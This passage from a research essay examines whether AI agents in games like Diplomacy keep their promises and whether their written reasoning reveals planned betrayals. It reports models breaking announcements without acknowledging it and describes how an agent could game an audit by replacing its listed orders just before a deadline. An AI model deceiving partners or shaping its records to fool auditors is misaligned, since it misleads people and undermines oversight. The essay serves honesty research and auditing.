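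The notes summarise messages the model has already sent, so a note may record a different intention from the one behind a promise. In one game, Kimi K2 played France and threatened Italy with war in autumn 1906 unless Italy withdrew its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. Italy complied, but France invaded in spring 1908. In its diary, the model described the French army in Tuscany as "positioned to threaten Italy". The note shows that the attack was deliberate, but not whether the model already planned it when it offered peace in 1906.

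Notes also do not determine the moves. The model receives its diary when it chooses its orders, but the program does not require the orders to follow it. In the repeated games run by Shi and colleagues, the models had privately planned most of their departures from public announcements. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses heavily unless one player accepts a smaller loss. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game. In the rest, the plan matched the announcement but the action did not, so an auditor relying on the plans would have missed them.

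Shi and colleagues acknowledge that even when a plan predicts the action, its text may not describe the process that produced the action. Their label of "premeditated" therefore rests only on what the model wrote.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in one-round versions of the same games. They assigned each announcement, told the model what the others had announced, and let it choose an action. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures on a scale from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic awareness. Most of the models typically broke their promises without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

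Because the models had not chosen these promises themselves, breaking them is weak evidence of dishonesty. The result matters more for auditing, because an auditor who read only the reasoning would often find no sign of a broken promise that would be obvious from comparing the announcement with the action.

Written reasoning still seems connected to what models do. *The Point of No Return* (2026) estimated how likely deception was after successive sentences in 100,000 pieces of reasoning from tasks such as bluffing and selling cars. The estimate often held steady for a long stretch, then changed abruptly at one sentence. That sentence may have influenced the model's decision or merely marked when the model made it. On current evidence, written reasoning is a useful clue to a model's behaviour, but an auditor cannot treat it as the plan that controls that behaviour.

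A program could give a single model a more reliable record by using standing orders. The model would list its orders for the turn before each message, and the program would submit the latest list when the turn ended. The list would determine the moves, as Cicero's planned orders do. So an agent can have a checkable plan without a separate planner, as long as the program carries out what the model recorded.

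Standing orders would leave a loophole, because a model could list peaceful orders, promise peace and then replace the list just before the deadline. Cicero also changes its orders after making promises, but its planner does not choose orders based on how they would look to an auditor. A language model might do so if it knew about the audit. The auditor would have to check whether anything that happened between the two lists could explain the change.

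### The missing comparison

A planner might make an agent easier to check without making it more honest. To measure the planner's effect on honesty, researchers would have to compare the same language model with and without a planner. A brief search found no such study.

Some experiments come close to comparing statements with plans, with and without a separate planner. Bakhtin and colleagues found that messages fitted Cicero's plan better when the dialogue model received intents, but they measured coherence in selected situations. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without the Thinker, but they counted wins and obvious errors, and a werewolf could avoid an error by hiding its role more skilfully. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) compares the economic results of an agent that plans separately with those of a prompted model, in a game that carries out signed deals automatically.

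Research on reasoning within a single model gives no clear prediction. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models recommend deception less often when they reason first, and that longer reasoning makes them more honest. But a model that recommends honesty may still lie when a lie would win a game. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poje and colleagues in which private deliberation instead increased strategic deception.

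A direct test could use one language model in four versions of a Diplomacy agent.

| Version | What chooses the orders | What the language model receives when it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | The language model, at the end of the turn | The board, the conversation and its own notes |
| Standing orders | The language model, before each message | The same, plus the orders in force |
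| Planner with a hidden plan | The planner | The board, the conversation and its own notes |
| Planner with a shared plan | The planner | The same, plus the orders in force |

Comparing the two versions with a planner would show how much difference it makes to give the language model the plan. The standing-orders and shared-plan versions both give the language model the orders in force, so comparing them would show the effect of having a planner choose those orders. For the language model alone, researchers could pause the game at each message and ask a copy of the model what orders it would give if the turn ended now. They would keep the answer out of the game so it could not influence later moves.

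All four versions should play against people and have the same instructions about honesty. They should also start from the same positions, since a player in a strong position may have less need to lie.

Researchers would then measure what share of the agent's promises contradicted its orders at the time of sending, and what share it had broken by the end of the turn. They could check statements about the board and past moves against the game's records. Experts who did not know which version had written a message could judge whether it was misleading in other ways.

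If one version broke 35% of its promises and the other broke 45%, detecting the difference would take about 375 promises from each, and somewhat more because promises within one game are related. If the shared plan reduced insincere promises but not broken ones, the planner would have made the agent more sincere without making its promises safer to rely on. Cicero's design suggests this result, because its dialogue model writes from the current plan while its planner gives little weight to earlier promises.
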